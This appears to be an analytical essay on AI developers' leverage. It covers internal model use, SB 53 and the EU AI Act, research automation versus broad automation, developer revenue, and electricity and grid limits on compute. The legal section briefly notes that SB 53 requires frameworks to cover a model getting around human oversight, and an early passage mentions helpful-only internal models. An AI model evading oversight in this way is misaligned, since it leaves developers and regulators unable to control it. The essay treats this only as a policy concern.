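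Internal systems may also have weaker safeguards than systems on sale. In research, developers use "helpful-only" models, which comply with harmful requests, and they have less commercial reason to make an internal system safe. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that thieves can steal a model and staff can misuse it before it goes on sale, so safety tests just before release come too late for those risks. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely inside the company.

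The weakest step in Apollo's argument is the claim that a huge advance would leave no visible signs. Automated research still seems to need a lot of compute for experiments, and Anthropic rents nearly all of its chips. Its suppliers can see how much capacity it rents, and investors can see how much it spends, but neither can see what research the chips are used for or how good the latest internal model is.

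Secrecy also depends on a company's staff and on which outsiders it lets in. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and told the public that progress there had sped up a great deal. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but METR had kept the right to say so. Outsiders therefore learned the conclusion and knew that much of the evidence was missing. Apollo had feared they would know far less. But METR had access because Anthropic agreed to it, and a company that wanted to hide its progress would presumably have refused.

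Apollo's proposed remedies include rules on which staff may use an internal system, an internal board to oversee its use, and confidential reports to government on what it can do. Apollo also suggests that governments could offer energy and better security in return. A developer that no longer needs customers would still need electricity and protection from theft, so governments could keep some leverage over it.

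### Legal duties for internal use

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws in the United States and the EU. They found that most used "deploy" in a way that could cover more than public or commercial release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses internal use. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

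The law exempts those summaries from public-records requests, so California officials may know about a model that Tiller has never heard of. A developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, which generally includes release to a selected group but not internal-only use. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

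The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use. Its duties for general-purpose models generally begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that point. According to its preamble, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could say that an unreleased model doing AI research fits this description. A regulator could answer that a model that writes and tests the next commercial model is essential to a product. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* mentions a separate memo that sets out arguments for applying the Act to internal use, along with possible exceptions and objections.

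Amodei now wants American law to go further. He notes that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for models that companies sell. His November outline adds evaluators inside the companies and "speed limits" on self-improvement, and both could apply to models they keep for internal use.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, propose a rule on how developers divide their compute. Each company would log what its chips do and publish the totals. In their example, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a developer's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to customers. They acknowledge that a company under pressure could cheat under the basic version of the rule, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

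A cap like this would also give customers back some leverage. If Larch had already reached its research limit, it couldn't use Tiller's 267 chips for more research. Tiller's departure would then cost Larch the full $2 million a month, unless Larch found another customer or permitted use for the chips.

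## Automating research or automating the economy as the source of advantage

A developer that moves chips from serving customers to research gives up sales today because it expects faster research to be worth more later. Arguments about whether that expectation is right often merge three claims.

- Research is the use of AI that will create the most economic value.
- AI will automate research before it automates most other work.
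- Whoever automates research first will gain an advantage over everyone else.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A model that makes every bank 10% more productive creates a lot of value but gives Tiller, the invented bank, no added advantage over its competitors. A model that only finds flaws in network software might add little to national income but still let one country read another's military plans.

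### The case for broad automation

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed the claims about value and order. They were responding to the view that AI will matter mostly because it speeds up science, which they found among the heads of the leading developers.

Their evidence about value comes from economic history. Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to research by private companies, and Erdil and Barnett add roughly as much for public research, so research explains about 20% of the growth. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

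They also compare how much output rises when one input grows by 1%. The figure is about 0.6% for labour in the United States, and they estimate about a fifth of that for research. At these rates, doubling labour would raise output by 52%, while doubling research would raise it by about 9%. They also consider a more generous estimate of 0.3% for research, which would raise the gain from doubling it to 23%.

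These comparisons assume that AI doubles whichever input it is used for, but doubling ordinary labour would take far more AI workers than doubling research labour. Erdil and Barnett note that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. The AI workers needed to double ordinary labour could therefore instead multiply research labour by about 21, which would raise output by 44% even on the lower estimate. This calculation is rough because it extrapolates far from the historical figure and ignores the equipment that research needs, but it suggests that broad automation is worth more mainly when AI workers are plentiful. While chips are scarce, an extra AI worker may add more value in research.

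But the company that employs that worker may not see much of the gain. Erdil and Barnett argue that companies will mostly sell AI for other work, partly because most of the benefit of research goes to people who did not pay for it. A developer keeps more of the benefit when it does research on its own models, because it can keep a better training method secret for at least some months.

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it takes over research. They looked at a survey's list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others require laboratory work, coordination with colleagues or long projects. They reason that AI that could do all of this could also replace most other workers.

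Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI research, though, because their work includes physical tasks such as preparing tissue samples, while AI researchers do nearly all their work on a computer. Much of that work is programming, which AI already does well. The argument is therefore stronger for research in general than for research that could start a software feedback loop.

### Replies about timing and power

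Critics gave several other reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. AI researchers are very well paid. If the first system to match a skilled person costs $150 an hour to run, a developer will use it in place of a researcher who costs $500 an hour, but Tiller won't use it in place of a loan officer who costs $40. Failures also matter less in research, since one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. Few rules require AI research to be done by a person, and developers know the job because they do it themselves.

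*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 essay, argues that every serious developer is trying above all to automate AI research. For now, it says, a developer would automate other work only to earn money or attract capital and staff. It predicts a year or two in which public models do other jobs much worse than they could, because the best people are working on skills that speed up research.

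Earning money turned out to be a large exception, at least for a company whose compute costs nearly $10 billion a quarter. Developers still seem to give research special weight. Anthropic earns its money from customers' ordinary work, but on Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop on automated AI research.

Broad automation may create more value, but the most important reply for leverage is that automating AI research, chip design, hacking and military technology could still add more to a country's power than a larger rise in consumption would. Suppose automated research puts one country a year ahead, and broad automation later makes every country twice as rich. The doubling of wealth is worth far more to the world, but a government afraid of its rivals may care more about who is ahead during that year.

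Erdil and Barnett could reply that ideas alone don't give anyone much power. A better chip design still needs a factory, and AI can speed up the factory and its suppliers only if people use AI throughout that industry. This seems right for chips and weapons, but less so for software, where a developer can use an idea within weeks. A research advantage may therefore appear in hacking and AI itself well before it appears in anything physical.

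### The loop that runs through deployment

A developer can also build a lead through sales. Revenue from a useful model pays for compute, which serves more customers and helps train a better model.

Customers' use can also provide data. An agent working in real offices runs into problems that nobody thought to put in a test, and the developer can train the next model on them if the customers' terms allow it. This data probably helps most with jobs that the developer's own staff don't do, because for AI research the developer can record its own researchers.

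A developer that sells to every industry might gain more powerful allies but also face opposition from more voters. Companies and public offices that rely on its model have a reason to oppose rules that would take the model away. But Erdil and Barnett expect AI to put many people out of work before it has its largest effects, and they think public opinion will change profoundly as a result.

Revenue is the easiest part of the loop to measure. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep its pace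 or slow to OpenAI's once it could no longer grow by taking market share.

The autumn's figures suggest that Anthropic's growth is slowing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, slightly more than the 45% first reported. Growth doesn't seem to have slowed further in October. The Chinese news item *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (TMTPost, 2026) puts annualised revenue at $81 billion at the end of that month, up $10 billion since the end of September.

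OpenAI's figures are less certain. *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and August, which implies that it started from about $20 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts it at $50 billion by early October. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expects to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

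| Company and measure | From | To | Growth if the pace lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualised revenue | about $20 billion, end of 2025 | about $50 billion, September 2026 | 3.4 times |
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion, third quarter of 2025 | $17.0 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 12 times |
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | $11.6 billion, second quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 4.6 times |
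| Anthropic, annualised revenue | $71 billion, end of September 2026 | $81 billion, end of October 2026 | 4.9 times |

Anthropic is still growing faster than OpenAI, but their growth rates are now fairly close. Even OpenAI's rate would more than triple revenue in a year.

### Who collects the money

For a long time, investors rather than customers paid for most of this loop. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that in the last quarter of 2025 Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. Half a year later it took in about twice what it spent. Sales also help attract investors, who put in $65 billion in one funding round in May.

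In the third quarter, however, Anthropic took in only about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on compute, largely because its short-term purchases were expensive. Compute owners therefore took some of the gain from its growth, and so did customers. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third.

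Compute owners could charge much more if AI became able to do most office work. Todd estimates that in the spring an H100 rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If those workers could fully replace people, and there were too few chips to meet employers' demand, he thinks the rental price could move towards an ordinary American office wage of about $50 an hour. A developer whose rivals sold equally good AI workers would then have to pay most of its revenue to the chip owners.

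The loop can also run backwards, because Anthropic owes most of its compute bills whether or not its customers stay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of its commitments are due before the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic could cover that even if it grew much more slowly than in 2026, but if customers cut back for a year, it would have to take the money from research or its savings.

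### Which loop is faster

Revenue and research both add to effective compute, so one can compare them. Suppose software efficiency used to improve by a factor g each year while physical compute grew fourfold, as Anthropic's spending on it has. Effective compute then grew by a factor of 4g a year. If AI makes overall progress P times as fast through better software alone, it adds a further factor of

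(4g)^(P − 1)

each year, which one can set against the factor of 4 from buying compute.

The result depends on how much AI has sped up research. In the spring, Todd thought AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and therefore progress about 1.2 times as fast. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic implies that AI contributed a factor of 1.7, or about 1.4 if Tadepalli is right that much of the acceleration came from extra compute for experiments.

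| Overall progress with AI's help | Yearly gain if g is 3 | Yearly gain if g is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 2.7 times | 4.4 times |
| 1.7 times as fast | 5.7 times | 13 times |

By Todd's spring figure, buying compute helped a developer much more than AI's help with research did. By the autumn, AI's help may have contributed more than buying compute at Anthropic, but only if METR's split is right or software improves quickly. If g is 3, the two contribute equally when P is about 1.6.

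The comparison is rough, since METR studied only one company and spending isn't the same as chips. The two loops also depend on each other. If automated researchers need more experiments, those experiments need funding, which at Anthropic now comes largely from customers. A developer might do best by running both loops, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing.

Automating the economy and automating research face different delays. Automating the economy brings in revenue, which can arrive within weeks but can't add computing power until more chips are made and installed. If all developers' revenues quadruple in a year, the supply of chips won't keep up, and much of the extra money will go into higher rents for chips. Automating research produces better software, which a developer can run on its existing chips as soon as it finishes testing.

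### Institutions and the pace of change

Both loops could move faster than the organisations meant to use AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation focused on this problem. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on the models.

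Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to pass clinical trials that take years. They want to ask how to make testing faster, for example with computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change. Some people instead conclude that AI won't change much, and others that a superintelligent system will find a way round the trials.

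Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had taken a similar view in 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but first had to spread through existing institutions.

Business purchases of AI grew very quickly in 2026. Tully reports that the number of Anthropic customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to about 11,900 a year later. The effect on profits is much harder to see, and many firms in Bain's survey reported only small savings.

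This is consistent with developers' revenue growth, because customers pay when they use a model but may profit only after they have reorganised their work. Customers who expect to profit later can therefore fund the deployment loop for a while. If the reorganisation takes five years and customers stop paying after two, developers will lose that revenue while still owing rent on their chips.

Slow institutions also make a lead in models less valuable in ordinary markets. Suppose a hospital group needs three years to rebuild its records, rules and staffing around AI. It hardly matters whether the group starts with the best model or one released six months earlier, because it will replace that model several times before it finishes. This gives leverage to organisations that know how to make such changes and are licensed to do so, and to compute owners, who get paid whichever model the hospital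 group uses.

AI research faces fewer of these obstacles, since one company can reorganise it without asking a regulator or retraining a profession. Kapoor and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that it will soon be fully automated. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. But a developer can gain a lot from agents that run experiments for people long before the agents can write a good paper alone, so these results are stronger evidence against full automation than against a large speed-up.

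### A brilliant developer with few customers

Rowan, another invented developer, has the same number of chips as Larch and much better research models, but it sells almost nothing. Each month it pays $100 million in rent and takes in $10 million. Its $3 billion from investors will last a little under three years, ignoring salaries. Larch's sales let it quadruple its compute every year. Software efficiency at both companies used to triple each year.

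Over the next year, Larch's effective compute grows 12-fold. Rowan has no new chips, so it needs software progress 2.3 times as fast as before to keep up. At three times the old pace, its effective compute grows 27-fold in the first year, and after two years it has five times as much as Larch. But if a shortage of experiments holds Rowan to twice the old pace, its effective compute grows only ninefold in the first year and it falls behind. Whether Rowan can win without customers therefore depends largely on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

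Rowan has little leverage in the meantime, even if it is winning. Nobody relies on its models, so it has nothing to withhold. Its investors can refuse it more money, and if its cloud company doubled the rent when the lease came up for renewal, Rowan's savings would last only about 16 months. To raise more money, it would have to show what its models can do, and its rivals would then learn what to aim for.

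A compute owner with a steady income would be Rowan's natural partner. Google, for example, could supply chips and wait years for a return, but would probably ask for a large share of Rowan or first use of Rowan's models. Rowan could refuse such terms only if several compute owners wanted the deal or if it could sell the model quickly enough to fund itself. Safe Superintelligence, which also has investors but no product, may face the same choice.

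### A country with older models and wide use

Suppose the best models available in one country are six months old and could do 40% of office work, and employers use them for half of that. In a second country, the newest models could do 45%, but employers use them for only a fifth of that. AI would then do 20% of office work in the first country and 9% in the second.

The country with older models is in the better position for growth and living standards because it gets more than twice as much work out of AI. To close that gap, its rival would have to change how its companies, hospitals and public offices work, which could take years. Training a better model wouldn't close it. If the lag stays the same, the country with older models will have today's best models in six months.

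The first country does need more chips, because it gets the same result at roughly two to three times the cost when using six-month-old technology, and it is also doing more than twice as much work with AI. If it can't buy or rent that much compute, its employers will have to go without some of the AI workers they know how to use.

Its main danger is a contest in which the older model can't do the job at all, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on the British AI Security Institute's hardest network. If a country put AI into its banks and power stations but defended them with older models, an attacker with the newest model would have many targets. Automated research would probably create more such gaps, because models would then improve more during a six-month lag.

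The country's leverage also depends on where its models come from. If it has rebuilt its tax office around a model that a foreign developer runs, the developer or the developer's government can threaten to switch the model off. The country may then need years to return to its old way of working. No developer can make that threat if the country runs an open-weight model on its own chips.

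## Electricity and grid access as the limit on compute

Every compute owner needs electricity for its chips, including a country that runs an open-weight model on its own chips. A company that can't get enough electricity to run its chips has no compute to rent out or withhold.

### Binding constraints

A *binding constraint* is the input that would raise output now if there were more of it. Suppose Pylon, the invented cloud company, has a data centre with 60 megawatts of electricity, which runs 40,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. If Pylon buys 10,000 more chips, electricity is its binding constraint, because one more megawatt would run about 670 of the new chips, while another thousand chips would sit unused. If Pylon instead had electricity for 50,000 chips but owned only 40,000, chips would be the binding constraint, even if the electricity was expensive and had taken three years to arrive.

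Whether chips or electricity limits compute can vary by place and over time. A company may be short of chips this year and short of electricity in 2028, but it has to apply for that electricity now.

Leverage also depends on whether anyone can withhold electricity or grid access. A utility with one spare connection and two applicants can ask for a concession in return for connecting one of them, if the law lets it choose. If every utility is waiting for transformers, compute owners have to wait too, but no utility can offer to end the wait in return for a concession.

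### From gigawatts to AI work

A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, and Seattle uses about 1.7 gigawatts at its peak. OpenAI has published the total power capacity of the data centres it rents. Epoch AI converted this into computing power using Nvidia's chip specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI had.

| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
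|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | about 100,000 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | about 400,000 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | about 1.7 million | 1.1 |

The last column covers the whole data centre. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the chips use about 40% of an AI data centre's power. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and losses.

At the 2025 ratio, a gigawatt powers about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Todd estimates that each H100 could run ten AI workers, so a gigawatt would support roughly 9 million AI workers if the chips did nothing else.

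OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year, while its computing power roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI puts that improvement at about 40% a year. A developer with a fixed supply of electricity could therefore increase its compute by about 40% a year, as long as it kept replacing older chips. If software efficiency also tripled each year, its effective compute would grow about fourfold annually.

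### Demand and the wait for a connection

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total demand worldwide grew by 3%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In its main forecast, the agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. That is an average of 108 gigawatts.

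The world could probably produce that much, but much of the growth is in a few places. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that NERC, which monitors the reliability of the North American grid, projected that summer peak demand would rise by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years. That increase is 69% larger than the one NERC had projected a year earlier.

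PJM, the largest American grid operator, already expects to fall short of its target for reserve capacity. It holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. *US Grid Constraints* (2026), by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, reports that the auction for 2027/2028 left PJM with a reserve of 14.4% above expected peak demand, against a target of 20%. The gap was about 6.5 gigawatts, which would power 5.8 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of compute to power. PJM can still supply customers with a reserve that low, but the risk of blackouts is higher.

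New power plants won't close the gap quickly. Gas turbines and the transformers that connect them now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Since 2020, developers in PJM have also cancelled about 24 gigawatts of planned power plants after signing connection agreements, mostly because of problems with permits, late equipment or financing.

Large customers also have to queue for a grid connection. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* put the processing time for requests of 200 megawatts or more at over 55 months. If OpenAI kept growing at the pace of recent years, its 1.9 gigawatts would become about 290 gigawatts before a utility had processed a request made at the end of 2025. OpenAI will have to either grow much more slowly or get most of its electricity without waiting in this queue.

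Even a signed agreement with a utility may not guarantee power on time. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in autumn 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it was short of finished buildings with power. Slow construction may have caused this as much as limited grid access, and he didn't say how many chips were waiting. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between chips sold and chips in operation doesn't show how many are waiting for power either, because it is based on an assumed installation time.

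### The case that power is not the limit

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, Pylon pays about $4.4 million a month to power 40,000 chips, which it rents to Larch for $100 million. If the price of electricity doubled, the extra cost would be less than 5% of the rent, but if the electricity didn't arrive, Pylon would lose all of the rent. Ostrovsky (2026) argues from the difference in cost, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, that a company prepared to pay for chips can probably pay for power too.

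One way to avoid the wait for a grid connection is to generate electricity on site, on the customer's side of the utility's meter (*behind the meter*). xAI, now part of SpaceX, used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. A large connection request can take 55 months, about 14 times as long.

Data centres could also use less power when demand peaks. Utilities build the grid for a few hours of extreme demand each year, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that 76 gigawatts of existing capacity would become available if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours. At OpenAI's ratio, 76 gigawatts would run 68 million H100-equivalents, more than chipmakers are likely to have sold by the end of 2026.

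Data centres could probably tolerate such cuts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's newer AI data centres aim to be available only 99% of the time and have no backup generators. That allows 88 hours of downtime a year, four times the 22 hours. But the cuts would come when grid demand was highest, which may also be when customers are busiest.

Chips may also run short before electricity does. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still said that demand for AI chips exceeded supply. Newer chips use electricity more efficiently, and those OpenAI added in 2025 did about twice as much computing per kilowatt as those it had in 2023. If owners had plenty of new chips but too little electricity, they would replace their H100s with newer chips, and the price of renting an H100 should fall. Instead, it rose sharply in the late summer of 2026. This suggests that owners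 lacked new chips, although they may also have kept their H100s because older buildings often can't cool the newer racks and replacing equipment takes months.

### How quickly the substitutes can arrive

SemiAnalysis is more pessimistic about the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American companies to add 21 gigawatts of data centres in 2026, while the grid gains barely 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year for all customers. They count only the power that solar farms and batteries can reliably supply when the grid is under most strain, which is much less than their full output. By this measure, the country's spare capacity is nearly gone and will be negative by 2027.

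But they expect on-site generation to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028, which would amount to more than 40 gigawatts by then. They and Epoch AI both think developers will find the power, and disagree mostly about how much of it the grid can deliver.

Critics think on-site generation will take longer. Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate* reports that Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus calls the 40-gigawatt timeline a fantasy. He expects batteries and flexible electricity use to fill the gap for the next three to five years. Voltus sells that kind of flexibility and SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so both have a commercial interest in the question.

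Batteries are also limited by how long they last. A four-hour battery helps with shortages of up to four hours. Once a region has enough of them, the remaining danger comes from longer shortages, and adding another helps little.

Data centres have barely begun to use electricity flexibly. Compute Law Blog's anonymous *Demand response and curtailment for large AI data centers* counts about 1 gigawatt of contracted reductions in power use, compared with the 76 that might be possible. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, regulators increasingly assume that AI data centres can't reduce their use at all. A utility that assumes this will plan for every site to draw full power when the grid is most strained, and will ask for expensive upgrades before connecting it.

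Planned on-site power plants have grown quickly. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. By June 2026, SemiAnalysis found several leading developers planning over 5 gigawatts each in Texas. A plant of that size needs a major gas pipeline and air permits, so its owner depends on a pipeline company and an environmental regulator instead of a utility.

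### One large site or many

A developer can answer customers' questions from almost anywhere, because each question can be processed separately. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, a negligible delay if the model takes a minute to answer. When one region is short of power, the developer can slow down its answers or, if it has spare chips in another region, send requests there. It may not have spare chips during a shortage.

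Pre-training is harder to divide between sites. Thousands of chips process a batch of text, combine their results and update the model's weights before starting the next batch. They can do this quickly within one site, but exchanging results between distant sites can leave expensive chips waiting.

Epoch AI worked out how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas plant with spare capacity. Its example model has 72 trillion weights and takes about 5 seconds to train on each batch of data. If the sites exchange their results in a quarter of a second, the run takes at most 5% longer. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

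Developers still prefer large sites because long links add points of failure and a network through several states needs many permits. Future training methods might also require more communication between chips. Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of up to a few gigawatts before they try anything like the 23-site plan. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

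A single 10-gigawatt site would give one utility leverage over the entire training run. In the 23-site plan, each site supplies between 300 and 800 megawatts, so a utility that refused to connect one would take away 3% to 8% of the developer's total power. Utilities may also prefer smaller sites, because if a developer goes bankrupt, it is easier to find new customers for 500 megawatts than for 10 gigawatts. A grid operator would keep more leverage than a utility, because its territory could include many of the sites. PJM's territory, for example, stretches from New Jersey to Illinois.

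Much of a developer's other work can also be split easily across sites, such as generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning. Only the largest training runs and experiments strongly favour a single site, and final training runs are a small part of research spending. A utility that refuses to connect a very large site can therefore delay a developer's biggest model while hardly affecting its sales.

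### The rules for large customers

On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between American states, ordered six regional grid operators to defend their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, or change them, within 60 days. They had to address faster connection studies, fair sharing of costs, on-site generation and services for flexible customers. They also had 30 days to explain how they would ensure enough generation.

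These orders did not by themselves change any operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). They also fell short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026).

PJM had its own plan, which would have let it cut off large users in a shortage if they hadn't arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected most of it in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and seemed discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On 16 November, PJM proposed studying requests from large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators proposed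 rules on flexible use and on customers that bring their own generation. If FERC accepts PJM's proposal, a year of study would be much shorter than 55 months, but building the lines and substations would take extra time.

The June orders don't cover most of Texas, which has a separate grid run by ERCOT. A 2025 state law, SB 6, sets rules for new users of 75 megawatts or more, and Compute Law Blog reports that it makes them reduce their use when the grid is under stress. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues explain that the law also lets the state's utility commission refuse or attach conditions to a data centre's deal to connect directly to an existing power plant, because the deal takes the plant's power away from other users. A data centre that builds a new plant avoids this review.

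In July 2026 ERCOT added two arrangements for large users. Under one, a campus that uses 1,000 megawatts can connect if it never takes more than 100 from the grid and generates the rest itself. Under the other, a 150-megawatt data centre without generators can connect at full size if it lets ERCOT cut its draw to 100 when lines are overloaded. Both give a developer more power sooner in return for accepting limits on its use of the grid.

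### Who gains from a shortage of power

Owners of sites that already have power gain the most. Suppose Pylon has bought 40,000 chips for a new data centre and can have its own gas plant running in six months. Another company has an empty building with 60 megawatts available today. By waiting, Pylon would lose $600 million in rental income, as much as the chips' electricity would cost in 11 years. It could therefore pay almost $600 million extra for the building. The seller couldn't get more than that because Pylon could wait for its gas plant instead. In their analysis for S&P Global, Levitt and Giuffre also expect companies to pay a premium for power that is available quickly.

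Cipher, which began as a bitcoin miner, had such a site and now leases it to Amazon. Owners of existing power plants are in a similar position. The energy company Vistra has a 20-year contract to supply up to 1,200 megawatts to an Amazon data centre beside its Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas.

Utilities gain less from controlling the wires than one might expect. Most American utilities are regulated monopolies, so a state commission limits what they can charge, and they generally can't auction places in the queue for a grid connection. They can ask customers for financial security, and the data-centre company Switch arranged a multi-billion-dollar letter of credit in 2026 to back such obligations. A utility's strongest leverage is its ability to delay a connection, but it earns little from the delay and may lose the customer to an on-site gas plant.

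Grid operators and regulators can delay or refuse many sites at once. They don't profit from the shortage, but they can attach conditions, such as flexible use or new generation, that a utility would find hard to impose alone.

When one town refuses a data centre, the developer usually builds it in another. Developers have more trouble when many places refuse together or a whole state does. Some local governments have passed moratoria on new data centres, which lawsuits now challenge as unconstitutional. The next governor of Texas won election after vowing a freeze, according to a headline that *Fortune* prints beside Roytburg's *AI experts return from China stunned* (2025). It isn't clear how much of a freeze a Texas governor could impose alone, but even a partial one would disrupt the many developers planning gas-powered sites there.

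Opposition to data centres depends partly on electricity bills, and the evidence on whether data centres raise them is mixed. In *Governing the Energy Bottleneck*, Wiseman and McHale (2026) write that large users are raising other customers' rates. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study in which states with faster-growing demand tended to have lower average prices, because more customers shared the cost of the same grid. But in the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Residents near xAI's first Memphis site complained about air pollution instead. Nitrogen dioxide levels there rose sharply after the company installed its turbines.

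Nearly all of this leverage is over compute that companies want to add. Existing data centers keep running when a county refuses a new site, and emergency power cuts last only hours. Anthropic could keep serving its customers and doing research through a long freeze on construction, but it would fall behind a rival that had already secured more power.

### China has the opposite shortage

China has plenty of electricity. *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, reports that China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar power in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of generation and storage of all kinds. Wind and solar farms average perhaps a quarter of their maximum output, so China's additions would supply about 108 gigawatts on average. The Daily Star cites estimates that Chinese industry pays about 30% less for electricity than American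 industry, and that American data centres could be 44 gigawatts short of power between 2025 and 2028.

Chinese companies owned only about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if their less efficient chips needed 3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, they would use 3 gigawatts, about 3% of what the new wind and solar farms supply. Electricity therefore can't be what limits China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

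Cheap power makes weaker chips more useful, but it can't make up for China's shortage of chips. A chip that needs three times as much electricity as an efficient one for the same work costs about twice as much to power at Chinese prices as the efficient chip does at American prices. Power is a small part of the total cost in either case.

The comparison could change if China got many more chips, either from its own factories or through looser export rules. Ten times as many chips would need about 30 gigawatts of power. China adds that much capacity in a few months, while an American company that received the same number of chips might still be waiting for a grid connection.
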